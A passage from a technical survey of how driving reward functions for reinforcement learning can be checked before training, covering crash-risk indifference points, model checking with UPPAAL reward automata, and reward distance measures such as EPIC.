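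A larger collision penalty would correct the order. Chen's reward subtracts 10 for a crash and would have to subtract more than 661 for the parked car to score higher. Even then, the reward would pass only the easiest test, in which the crash is certain.

### How much risk a reward accepts

Real decisions about driving involve a chance of crashing, so the third check asks how large that chance can be before the reward favours staying parked. Suppose a car completes its drive with probability p and crashes halfway otherwise. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which this gamble has the same expected return as staying parked:

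G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

A car that is more reliable than p should drive, according to the reward, and a less reliable one should stay where it is. A probability per trip is hard to compare with accident statistics, so Knox and colleagues convert it to kilometres per collision. At the indifference point there are p / (1 − p) successful drives for every crash. Each covers the full route, and the drive that crashes covers half of it, so

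km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

If staying parked on a 10 km route returns 0, a successful drive 50 and a crash −100, then driving and staying parked have the same expected return when the success rate p is 100 / 150 = 2/3, or two successful drives for every crash. Counting a crash as half a route, that is (2 + 0.5) × 10 = 25 km per collision. This reward correctly ranks the parked car above the crash, but it also ranks driving above staying parked for any car that averages more than 25 km between collisions.

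To find the crash return that a stricter standard would require, it helps to rewrite the number of successes per crash as

p / (1 − p) = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(idle)).

Suppose a regulator requires one million km per collision. On a 10 km route, that is 99,999.5 successful drives for each crash. If parking returns 0 and a successful drive returns 50, the crash return has to be −50 × 99,999.5, or about −5 million. The required penalty grows in proportion to the required distance per collision, so a reward that allows collisions 1,000 times too often needs a penalty roughly 1,000 times larger.

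Only Cai's and Isele's rewards have an indifference point, because the other seven score a guaranteed crash above parking. The point is 1.02 km per collision for Cai's and 0.11 km for Isele's. For comparison, the researchers estimated how far a drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives per collision, using that age group's rate of police-reported crashes and assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. Even under Cai's reward, the strictest of the nine, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score about as well as a parked car.

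The comparison with human drivers is a little unfair to both rewards. Isele's agent only drives about 20 metres across a junction, and Cai's drives 40 metres through a crowd. Both tasks are probably much more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary driving, which includes long stretches of quiet road. The human figures also leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police. But the tolerated risk per attempt doesn't depend on the length of the route, and it is still high, at about one crash in six crossings for Isele's reward and one in 26 drives for Cai's.

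The result also depends on the penalty for staying parked. Isele's agent receives a small penalty for every moment it waits, and when its view is blocked, the time limit is 60 seconds instead of 20. Waiting for the full time limit then carries a total penalty of 3 points instead of 1. With everything else unchanged, the tolerated distance falls from 110 metres per collision to about 47. The designers presumably extended the limit because an agent with a blocked view needs to wait longer, but the extension also makes the reward more tolerant of crashes.

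### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from driving?

A crash return of −5 million makes it much harder for an untrained agent to earn more by driving than by staying parked. With a crash return of −100, driving in the example earns more than parking if the agent crashes on fewer than one trip in three. At −5 million, it has to crash on fewer than about one trip in 100,000. No agent drives that well when it starts to learn, so it may never leave its parking space.

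Knox and colleagues would still set the true penalty first, then help the agent cope with it by starting from a good policy or using a milder penalty early in training. They add that a permanently low penalty wouldn't work for long, because a penalty mild enough to get an inexperienced agent moving becomes too mild as the agent improves.

Software can also shrink large penalties by *clipping* rewards, which limits each one to a fixed range, often −1 to 1, to keep learning stable. Knox lists clipping among the pitfalls of reward design and gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. After clipping to that range, a collision gives −1 and arriving still gives +1. If parking returns 0, the indifference point is then one crash for every successful drive, which anyone who checked only the written formula would miss.

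A designer still needs some basis for choosing the number. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so the terms need no separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km ride is worth $10 more to its passenger than staying at home, and only fatal crashes count, the two options would break even at about one fatal crash per 1.16 million rides, or 11.6 million km. These numbers are only illustrative, but a penalty in the millions can follow from ordinary public accounting. The researchers knew of no one who had trained a driving agent on such a reward.

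### Loopholes, gaps and double counting

The loophole check tests whether the reward encourages bad behaviour seen in a trained agent. The survey found no catastrophic loopholes, possibly only because the designers had noticed the worst ones during tuning and changed the reward. The closest thing to a loophole was a racing car that stayed in the middle of the track. Its reward was its speed along the track multiplied by a factor that shrank as it moved away from the centre line, so the reward encouraged it to stay near the centre.

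To check for missing attributes, Knox and colleagues listed eight that a complete driving reward should include: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. All ten rewards they studied closely lack at least one. Most include time, collisions and progress in some form, and Isele's includes only those three.

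The researchers call this exercise highly subjective. Cai's reward, for instance, penalises acceleration, which could count as a rough measure of both fuel use and comfort. But the penalty doesn't capture the fright a passenger can feel when a car brakes safely but later than a human would. The journal version counts this kind of gap as a fault, which is debatable. A reward for crossing one junction in a simulator can reasonably ignore tyre wear, and a check that every reward fails doesn't help a designer choose between them.

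Redundant attributes measure the same outcome twice. If a reward has one term for collisions and another for repair bills, a dented bumper counts under both. Deleting the collision term would ignore injuries to people, and deleting the repair term would ignore wear from rough driving. The researchers propose splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car, then removing the last part. They don't report how many rewards have this problem. Wang's reward may be an example, since it has one term for keeping close to the desired speed and another for distance travelled, and a car that drives too slowly scores worse on both.

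### How the designers worked and what they left out

The last two checks concern the design process and the published description. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error. This method is also used outside driving. Knox reports a survey of 24 experienced reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way.

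Trial and error also makes published comparisons less reliable. If a team tunes the reward with one algorithm and then compares several algorithms on that reward, the one used for tuning has an advantage. The final training run is also probably longer than the trial runs, so the agent may find behaviour that the designer could not have seen while tuning.

A paper passes the check for incomplete descriptions if it states the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. Of the ten papers, only the one by Liang and colleagues states all four. Its reward function is still one of the seven that rank the crash above the parked car, so a complete description does not guarantee a sensible reward.

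Even the papers' own authors couldn't always supply the missing details. The CARLA paper's first author could only say that the discount factor was probably 0.99. Chen's reward accumulates every 0.1 seconds but reaches the agent every 0.4 seconds, and the discount applies once per 0.4-second interval. A reader who didn't know that would calculate the wrong discounted return. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with missing details also tend to have worse rewards, but they haven't tested this.

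### Which checks a program could run

The researchers did all of this by hand. The table shows what input each check needs and how much of the work a program could do. The survey doesn't address automation, so the last column is a judgement based on how each check works. The fault and warning labels follow the journal version.

| Check | Failure means | Input needed | Could a program run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
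| Unsafe shaping | Fault | The formula, with hints and goals marked separately | Partly. A person has to say which terms are hints. |
| Preference ordering | Fault | Pairs of drives and a verdict on each pair | Yes, once it has the pairs and verdicts. |
| Risk tolerance | Fault | Three returns, the route length and an acceptable collision rate | Yes, but people have to set the acceptable rate. |
| Loopholes | Fault | A bad drive by a trained agent and a corrected version of it | Partly. It can compare the returns, but someone has to recognise the drive as bad. |
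| Missing attributes | Fault | The formula and an agreed list of what matters | Partly. It can match terms to the list, but whether a term really covers an item is a judgement. |
| Redundant attributes | Warning | The definition of each term, and preferably some drives | Partly. It can flag terms that rise and fall together. |
| Trial-and-error design | Warning | A history of how the designer changed the reward | Only if the designer kept a log. |
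| Incomplete description | Warning | The paper or the configuration file | Yes, for whether the details are there. |

The shaping check can be automated if the designer has written the hints as a separate function. In a model with finitely many states, the definition of F gives one linear equation for each possible move, with the potentials as the unknowns. A program can check whether any potentials satisfy all these equations and are zero wherever a drive ends. If none do, the hints are not potential-based and could change which policy is best.

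Knox considers comparing preference orderings the most powerful method he knows for finding flaws in a reward. The survey used it on only one pair of drives, and Isele's reward passed that test even though it tolerates a crash on every sixth crossing. A program could compare thousands of pairs just as easily. Later work, including *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), scores rewards by how well they agree with human rankings.

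## How can a model checker test a driving reward before training?

Calculating returns by hand exposes a flaw only if somebody thinks of the right drive to calculate. With a *model checker*, the designer instead supplies a simplified formal model and a property that the reward should have, and the program searches every state the model can reach for a violation. If it finds one, it returns a *counterexample*, a run of the model that ends in the violation.

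At least two research projects, one in Gothenburg in 2018 and one at Mälardalen University in 2024, have tested driving rewards before training with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters. Both reported that agents mostly learned faster from rewards designed this way, but neither counted how many reward flaws the checks catch or miss. Several of the published properties don't match the explanations printed beside them, which is a serious problem because a model checker can only test the property it is given.

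### Machines, clocks and counterexamples

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed list of states, and events move it from one state to another. A *timed automaton* adds clocks, which all run at the same rate and can be reset to zero by a move. Designers can attach clock conditions to moves and to states, as Gu, Tan and colleagues (2024) explain in *CommonUppRoad*. The machine can make a move only while the move's condition holds, and can stay in a state only while the state's condition holds.

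Suppose a designer wants to penalise a car for crawling for more than ten seconds. The machine starts in a state called Moving, and its clock resets whenever the car exceeds 5 km/h. Once the clock passes ten seconds, the machine moves to a state called Stuck, where the car loses a point at every step. An ordinary reward R(s, a, s′) depends on a single step, so it can't do this unless the car's state includes how long it has been crawling.

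Researchers call a reward written this way a *reward machine* or *reward automaton*. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) defines it by a finite set of machine states U, a starting state u₀, a rule δᵤ that gives the next machine state from the current one and the events just observed, and a rule δᵣ that assigns a reward function to each move between machine states. The reward then depends only on the current states of the environment and the machine, so standard learning algorithms still work, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out.

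A clock can take infinitely many values, so a program can't try them one at a time. UPPAAL instead groups the values into *zones*. In the example, all clock readings from zero to ten can share a zone because the machine can make the same moves at any of them. This makes the search finite, and it still covers everything in the model.

The designer writes the property as a query. Four forms are enough to follow both driving projects.

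| Query | True if |
|---|---|
| A[] P | P holds in every reachable state |
| A[] (P imply Q) | Q holds in every reachable state where P holds |
| E<> P | some run reaches a state where P holds |
| E[] P | P holds all the way along some run |

Most reward properties have the form "in all reachable states, if P then Q". *MoVEMo*, from the Gothenburg project by Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, gives a toy example with two state machines. One represents the environment and produces values of a variable x. The other sets the reward to 1 if x is at most 20 and to −1 otherwise. The designer might then check that the reward is negative whenever x exceeds 20, which is written A[] (x > 20 imply reward < 0).

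Checking even a property this simple can reveal a one-step delay that someone reading the rule "negative above 20" could easily overlook. Suppose the designer has accidentally made the reward machine test x just before the new value arrives. If x jumps from 10 to 30, the machine tests the old value and sets the reward to 1. UPPAAL would return this one-step run as a counterexample because it ends with x at 30 and a positive reward.

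### Driving goals as state machines

In MoVEMo, the Gothenburg team's method, the designer draws each driving goal as a separate state machine and assigns a reward to each of its states. Other simple state machines represent the signals the reward uses, such as speed, and can produce any value within a set range. UPPAAL then checks the designer's properties against all these values, and the designer corrects the reward until every property holds.

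Software then translates the machines into a *monitor*, a small Java program that runs alongside the learning agent, follows the car's signals and issues the reward. Conditions on moves stay the same, clocks become timers, and messages between machines become events from the simulator. Automatic translation avoids the mistakes a designer could introduce by rewriting the checked reward by hand.

Mallozzi and his co-authors tried the method in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with five goals:

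- Staying in the middle of the lane. The machine has four states, for the centre, the edge of the road, and off the road to the left or right. The agent loses more if it keeps steering the wrong way.
- Keeping to 100 km/h on straights and slowing down for curves.
- Avoiding damage, with a fixed penalty each time the car suffers some.
- Not getting stuck. A car that barely moves for a while is penalised, but the reward also encourages hard steering that might free it.
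- Keeping away from other cars, with one machine for each side of the vehicle.

The team reports a model of 6 automata with 21 states in total. The goals as described would need at least seven automata, since the other cars alone take four. The signals the team names as modelled also don't include the sensors that detect opponents. UPPAAL may therefore have checked a smaller reward than the one the agent learned from, although the team doesn't say so.

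The paper doesn't mention any vehicle dynamics in the checked model either. If each signal can take any value in its range at any moment, speed can jump from 0 to 100 km/h in one step. A successful check is then stronger in one way, because the property holds even for combinations of signals that no car could produce. But some counterexamples may be physically impossible, and the model can't compare the returns of realistic drives. The team's two published properties concern only the reward at a single moment, so checking them wouldn't show whether crashing halfway through a drive scores higher than staying parked.

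### Two properties that may not test what they should

In words, one of the published properties is that the speed reward should be negative if the car deviates from its target speed by more than 10 km/h. The formula, slightly simplified, is

A[] (goingStraight and goalSpeed − speed > 10 imply speedReward < 0).

With a target of 100 km/h, a car at 80 gives a difference of 20, so the property applies. A car at 130 gives −30, which is not greater than 10, so the property doesn't apply, and a reward that gave points for speeding would pass this check. Taking the absolute value of the difference would fix the formula.

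The other property is about a car that is in the centre of the road, undamaged and within 10 km/h of its target speed. Its overall reward should be positive. But the formula contains two speed conditions,

speederror < 10 and goalSpeed − speed > 10,

and the paper never defines speederror. If it means the size of the gap between the target and the actual speed, no car can satisfy both conditions. The "if" part is then never true, and the property holds whatever the reward is, even if the reward is always −1. Logicians call such a property *vacuously true*.

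If speederror instead means actual speed minus target speed, both conditions can hold, but only if the car is more than 10 km/h too slow. The property would then require a positive reward for slow cars, possibly including one stopped in the middle of the lane, and wouldn't cover the cars it was meant for.

The extra condition also appears in the other property, so it may only be a copying error in the paper, and the team may have run the correct query. Mallozzi (2021) reprints the formula unchanged in *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*.

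The designer can check for this mistake with one more query. For any property "if P then Q", running E<> P shows whether any run makes P true. If none does, the property holds without Q ever being tested. The same problem occurs when language models learn to write specifications for software. *SpecRL* (2026) scores trivial specifications such as "requires false" as zero, because a meaningless specification that passes verification could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

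### Did the checked reward work better?

Mallozzi and colleagues compared their reward with an existing one for the same simulator,

R = V cos θ − V sin θ − V · |p|,

where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and p its distance from the centre line. They repeated the training 100 times for each reward, and each repetition ended once the agent had learned to drive and completed 20 laps. The table shows the averages.

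| Reward and track | Time (hours) | Episodes | In the centre of the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward, no opponents | 3.4 | 302.8 | 60.9% | 5.3% |
| State-machine reward, no opponents | 2.1 | 146.2 | 83.6% | 4.6% |
| Existing reward, with opponents | 13.1 | 1,312.7 | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| State-machine reward, with opponents | 12.0 | 925.7 | 61.4% | 37.2% |

On an empty track, the state-machine reward cut training time by 38% and the number of episodes by about half. With opponents, it cut training time by only 8%, and the car got stuck more often than under the existing reward. Getting stuck is one of the five problems the new reward was meant to prevent. The researchers acknowledge that the agent did worse with opponents and think the reward could be improved.

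The comparison can't show whether verification helped. The existing reward encourages the car to go as fast as possible, whereas the new one sets a target of 100 km/h, which may itself make it easier to complete 20 laps. The new reward also uses more information about the road and the other cars. To measure the effect of verification, the team would have had to train agents on the same state machines before and after correcting the errors UPPAAL found. They write that the checks helped them fix mistakes, but don't describe the mistakes or say how many there were.

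The existing reward would have been a good test case because, as printed, it subtracts V sin θ without taking the absolute value. If θ can be negative, a car on the centre line earns 1.41 times its speed when it points 45 degrees to one side, but only its speed when it points straight ahead. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copied the formula would end up rewarding the car for driving at an angle. A designer could catch the error by checking that, in every reachable state, the car would earn at least as much if it pointed straight ahead at the same speed and position.

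### Is there a safe drive to reward?

A trained car may also stay parked because the scenario contains no safe way through. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) therefore checks the scenario before the reward. Gu uses CommonUppRoad, which converts traffic scenes into UPPAAL models. The scenes come from CommonRoad, an open-source toolset with almost 4,000 scenes from real traffic. Unlike the published MoVEMo model, these models include how the car moves, so they can be used to add up rewards over a whole drive.

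Gu runs four queries at this stage, labelled Qa to Qd:

- Qa estimates, from random simulations, how likely the controller's measurements are to differ from the true values by more than a threshold.
- Qb tests whether any run avoids both collisions and leaving the road.
- Qc adds the condition that the car reaches its destination.
- Qd looks for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the other vehicles do. Such a strategy can serve as a *safety shield*, which restricts the agent to safe actions during training.

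If Qb fails, no drive in the model is safe, so changing the reward will not help. The designer has to change the scenario, the car's available actions or the timing of its decisions.

Qc has a problem similar to those in the Gothenburg properties. It has the form E<> (no collision and on the road and at the goal), so it only requires these conditions to hold at the moment of arrival. Unless the model stops at a collision, a car that hit something on the way and then reached its destination would satisfy Qc. Gu describes Qc as a test for a safe path to the goal, which would also require no collisions at any earlier moment.

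### A reward automaton with safety first

Gu's reward automaton keeps running totals for safety, progress and comfort, and its states follow that order of priority. If the car is too close to an obstacle, the automaton enters the unsafe state S4 whatever else is happening. Lack of progress matters only if the car is safe, and discomfort matters only if the car is also making progress. The table shows how fast each total changes and the agent's reward per unit of time if, as in Gu's experiment, that reward is the plain sum of the three.

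| State | Safety | Progress | Comfort | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: normal driving | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| S2: uncomfortable driving | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| S3: no progress | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| S4: too close to an obstacle | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each unit of time spent too close to an obstacle therefore scores 4 points less than normal driving. Each unit spent making no progress or driving uncomfortably scores 2 points less. One unit of danger is penalized as much as two units of waiting, and progress counts no more than comfort, despite the stated order. The order only determines which state the automaton enters when several things go wrong at once.

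Gu checks the automaton with four more queries, three of which test whether the reward responds to the right situation but not whether its values are sensible. Qe tests whether the automaton is in S4 whenever the car is too close to an obstacle. Qf tests whether it is in S3 whenever the car is safe but not getting closer to its goal. Qg tests whether it is in S2 whenever the car is safe and making progress but accelerates or turns too sharply, for example at more than 80% of the maximum.

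Gu explains Qf as penalising a car whose distance to the goal increases, but the formula also covers a car whose distance stays the same. A parked car is therefore in S3 and earns 1 per unit of time, whereas under Gu's explanation it would stay in S1 and earn 3, as much as a car driving normally.

Qh, the only query about the totals, requires that the weighted sum of the three totals never be above zero in S4, so that progress and comfort can't make up for unsafe behaviour. With positive weights, the automaton as drawn can't satisfy this. After ten units of normal driving, each total is 10. If the car then gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton enters S4 with a sum well above zero. UPPAAL should return this drive as a counterexample. Gu doesn't report the result of Qh.

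Qh may be too strict, since it treats any reward earned before a near miss as a fault, but it points to a real problem, which is that a car that crashes can score higher than one that stays parked. Suppose a run lasts 100 units of time, a collision subtracts 100 points once, and the wrecked car stays beside the obstacle in S4. A car that drives normally for 80 units and then crashes scores 240 − 100 − 20 = 120, while a parked car scores 100 under the formula for Qf. In runs of up to 50 units, however, no crash can score higher than parking, so a reward that fails on longer drives can pass a test on short ones.

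Gu's text and diagram give different collision rules, and the one in the text seems to contain a worse flaw. In the text, a collision divides the safety total by a large number such as 100. A total of 40 would fall to 0.4, as intended, but a total of −40 would rise to −0.4, so an agent with a negative total could erase most of it by crashing. In the diagram of the automaton, a collision subtracts 100, so a total of −40 falls to −140. The mistake is therefore in the wording, but anyone who programmed the reward from the text would create a loophole.

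### The left-turn experiment

Gu tested the approach on one scenario, in which a car has to turn left at a junction without getting too close to a moving obstacle. The experiment compared the automaton with a plain reward function,

r = 10 · safe + (5 + 100 · goal) · prog + comf,

where each word stands for 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Away from the goal, normal driving scores 16, waiting safely and smoothly scores 11, and making smooth progress dangerously close to an obstacle scores 6. The formula never goes below zero, and a collision scores no worse than a near miss.

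| Reward | Time to compute the shield | Learning time | Learning episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, no shield | – | 15.1 s | 20 |
| Plain reward, no shield | – | 310.8 s | 500 |
| Automaton, with shield | 34.8 s | 15.1 s | 20 |
| Plain reward, with shield | 34.8 s | 16.0 s | 20 |

Without a shield, learning was about 20 times faster with the automaton, but adding a shield almost eliminated the difference. Learning with the shield and the plain reward took 50.8 seconds, so most of the benefit came from keeping the agent away from dangerous actions, which either the automaton or the shield could do. Gu reports only one time for each combination and no measure of variation, so the gap between 15.1 and 16.0 seconds probably means little.

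Qb and Qc together took less than 3 seconds on a laptop, and Gu reports computation times of under 20 seconds for the reward queries. The checks also helped Gu choose weights for the plain reward by exposing settings in which the accumulated reward for progress exceeded the punishment for unsafe situations. This is the clearest example in either project of a model checker finding a flaw in a driving reward before training. Gu says trial and error would have taken much longer, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

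It also did not measure how many flaws the queries would find in rewards that other people had written. A better test would be to model the nine published rewards whose returns Knox and colleagues calculated, and have people write queries without knowing those results. Seven of the nine rewards favour a crash over parking, so the test would show how many of the seven the queries catch and how many false alarms they raise. Neither project tried anything like this, so their results are good evidence that the method can run on a driving reward but weak evidence about how reliable it is.

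### How much of the road fits in the model

A model checker examines every combination of signal values, and the number of combinations grows quickly with more signals or smaller steps between values. Mallozzi and colleagues gave each signal a lower limit, an upper limit and a fixed step. Four signals with 100 values each make 100 million combinations, and halving every step multiplies that by 16. The racing car also has 36 sensors for opponents, which alone would make 10³⁶ combinations with only ten values each. A designer therefore has to leave signals out or use coarse steps, and the check can miss a flaw that occurs only between two of the chosen values.

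Longer drives cause a similar problem. In their first tests of CommonUppRoad, Gu and colleagues limited ten scenarios to ten units of time and placed the cars close to their goals. UPPAAL found a safe strategy for each in under 30 seconds. In another test, they extended one scenario step by step, and the computing time rose exponentially with the time limit. This is a problem for reward checking because rewards often go wrong only after small amounts have added up. A search limited to 50 units of time would miss the late crash in Gu's automaton.

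Sometimes a much smaller model, without other traffic or a road map, is enough. For the car on a blocked road, where the penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for a crash, the designer needs to model only one stationary car and one clock, because the waiting penalty equals the clock reading. A query that this penalty never exceeds 100 points would fail as soon as the clock passed 100, and zones let the model checker find this with little computation however long the wait is. But the designer has to suspect the problem already to choose such a model, which takes away some of the advantage over doing the sums by hand.

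Exhaustive checking also has a limit that faster computers can't remove. A car combines continuous motion with the separate decisions of its software, and engineers call a model of this combination a *hybrid automaton*. Gu notes that whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given state is *undecidable* in general, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly for every model. So an exhaustive check has to use a simpler model of the car's motion.

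Gu's solution is to store quantities such as position as whole numbers, so that 2.12 becomes 21,200 ten-thousandths, and to update them in small steps. Gu computed a safety shield, then ran 100 simulations with the continuous motion restored. With four decimal places and frequent sensor readings, the car always kept more than the safe distance. With only one decimal place, or twice the time between readings, the shielded car sometimes came too close. A reward query on such a coarse model could give equally misleading results.

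Finally, the model checker tests a model of the reward, but the agent learns from a program that may differ from that model. MoVEMo's automatic translation makes a mismatch less likely, although the result still depends on the translation being correct and on the simulator's signals staying within the modelled ranges. Gu's experiment needed no translation because the agent learned inside UPPAAL. A team that trained its agent in another simulator would have to write the reward again there.

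### What has followed

Since 2024, researchers have extended reward machines mainly to help agents learn. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to them, partly because ordinary reward machines can't express precise timing. One example is a car that must slow down for three seconds so a pedestrian can cross. These *timed reward machines* can also penalize the agent for each moment it spends in a particular state. In a small example with a discount factor of 0.9, two runs take the same actions but wait in different places, and the one that waits in the better place has a return of about 6.4 instead of 5.1.

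These machines closely resemble the timed automata that UPPAAL already searches, so UPPAAL should be able to check at least the simpler ones before training. Roy and colleagues use them for learning and test the resulting policies on standard benchmarks, not on driving.

Other work uses formal methods during or after training. After MoVEMo, Mallozzi and another group of co-authors built monitors that block an agent's unsafe actions during training and penalise it for attempting them. Mallozzi reports that in 150 randomly generated grid worlds, the monitors blocked every violation and agents learned up to 55% faster. The monitors protect the agent from some consequences of a bad reward but don't show what is wrong with the reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) includes model checking in its guidance for assuring a trained agent and applies it to a vehicle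 after training. The paper says most models will probably need some abstraction, but argues that building a model is still worthwhile because it makes people explore the problem.

Qian and Mitsch work in the opposite direction, generating the safety parts of the reward from a formal model of the system that they have already verified. The designer then doesn't have to write those parts by hand and check them afterwards. However, the result is only as good as the verified model, and somebody still has to decide how heavily to weight safety relative to progress and comfort.

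Designers can also test the reward program directly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studies programs that score language models' answers in mathematics, coding and calls to software tools during training. It recommends *fuzzing* these programs before training, which means running them on many generated inputs to find wrong answers that they accept. A driving team could fuzz its reward code with unusual speeds, angles and collisions. This could find errors in the actual program, including any introduced after the model check. However, fuzzing tries only a sample of the possible inputs, and the team would still need a rule for deciding which rewards are wrong.

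## How can a reward be scored against data or another reward without training?

A program can score a reward function before training by measuring its distance from a reward that people already trust, or by counting how often the reward function ranks drives as people do. Both methods give a number, so a designer can see whether a change made the reward better or worse.

Distances between rewards have stronger mathematical guarantees than rankings, but they need a trusted reward to compare against, and driving has no agreed one. By design, they also ignore a fault that can make a crash score higher than parking. Rankings are easier to obtain and can expose that fault. The test closest to real driving used a racing game, and rankings predicted training results reliably there only when there were far more of them than the researchers had used to design their rewards.

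### Why the raw numbers mislead

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the obvious way to compare two rewards, averaging the gap between them over every step, can mislead in both directions. If a designer multiplies the junction reward by 100, every number changes a lot but every policy keeps its rank. If the designer instead divides the original reward by 1,000 and makes a second copy with all the signs reversed, the two copies never differ by more than 0.02 at any step, yet one favours crossing and the other favours crashing.

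Potential-based shaping causes a similar problem because it changes the reward at almost every step without changing the best policy in a discounted drive that never ends. A useful distance between two rewards should therefore be zero when they differ only in scale and shaping.

### How EPIC compares two rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They believe it was the first method to evaluate rewards numerically without training a policy.

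The first step removes the shaping by replacing each reward with a standard version, its *canonical form*:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. The formula adds the average reward for leaving s′, then subtracts the average reward for leaving s and the average reward over all moves. If a designer raises the potential of s, the reward for every move out of s falls by the same amount. The average reward for leaving s falls equally, so subtracting it cancels the change.

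The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen collection of moves, the *coverage distribution*, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 if the two canonical forms rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposites.

Suppose a toy road has three places: the start, halfway and the destination. The trusted reward gives 3 for any move that ends at the destination and 0 for any other. A second reward doubles this and adds a hint, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6 for the three places. Without discounting, the second reward gives these values:

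| From | To start | To halfway | To destination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Halfway | −3 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Destination | −6 | −3 | 6 | −1 |

The average of all nine values is 2. The canonical value of going from the start to the destination is 12 + (−1) − 5 − 2 = 4, and from halfway to the destination it is 9 + (−1) − 2 − 2 = 4. All moves to the destination have a canonical value of 4, and all others have a value of −2.

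The trusted reward depends only on where a move ends, so its canonical form is just the reward minus its average, which gives 2 and −1. These are half the other reward's canonical values, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Without the first step, the correlation would be 0.875 and the distance 0.25, even though both rewards have the same goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the simpler canonical form for goal-only rewards to score a reward computed by a vision-language model.

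### Does a small distance predict good behaviour?

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the *regret*, which is how much return, under the trusted reward, one loses by using the best policy for the other reward. The regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the trusted reward and K is larger if the coverage distribution neglects moves that the best policies make. In a model with 1,000 states and five actions, evenly spread coverage guarantees only that K is no more than five million. The bound shows that the regret disappears as the distance approaches zero, but it won't tell a designer how small a distance is small enough.

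Their experiments are more informative. In one, an agent had to steer around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned four rewards from data by different methods, measured each one's distance from the true reward, and then trained policies on the learned rewards. They also moved the wall and trained again.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
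| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance clearly separates the two good rewards from the two bad ones, even in a maze that wasn't used to measure it. But the sample is small, and the distance doesn't rank the two good rewards correctly in the changed maze.

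EPIC can also find differences that don't show in a trained agent's behaviour. Two of the paper's rewards for small grid worlds have the same best policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends to. If it sometimes slips, only one of the rewards favours a detour away from a cliff. A designer who watched agents only on the non-slippery grid could think the rewards equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

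A simpler alternative is to correlate the total returns of whole runs, much as Pan and colleagues did with their traffic rewards. When Gleave and colleagues tried this, they got a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, because shaping adds an amount to each run's return that depends on the run's starting state.

### The answer depends on the data

Gleave and colleagues also built a reward called Mirage to make their own method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Policies trained on Mirage did terribly, with an average return of −30.4. Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.02 on data from a random agent and practically zero on data from an expert, because neither went near the spot often enough. On a mixture of the two datasets, the distance was 0.40.

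Collisions pose the same problem for driving. Suppose a trusted reward gives 0 for waiting, 1 for crossing a junction and −1,000 for crashing, while a designer's reward differs only in giving −10 for crashing. Under the trusted reward, trying to cross has a higher expected reward than waiting only if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 1,001, but under the designer's reward the threshold is 1 in 11. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, so the EPIC distance between them is easy to calculate. The table assumes that waiting and crossing are equally common in the data.

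| Share of moves that end in a crash | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| One in three | 0.04 |
| One in a thousand | 0.47 |
| None | 0 |

A team that used only recordings of careful human drivers would get the result in the last row and conclude that the two rewards were identical. Adding as many crashes as possible doesn't help either, because in the first row the crashes dominate the correlation and both rewards penalize crashing. Anyone who reports an EPIC distance for a driving reward should therefore report the coverage distribution with it.

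### What DARD and STARC repair

EPIC's first step averages over random pairs of states, including pairs that no car could move between in one step, such as opposite sides of a city. A reward learned from data can return almost any number for such a move. A handwritten progress term also gives strange values, because it counts the jump as thousands of metres of progress.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, to avoid this. Its formula is

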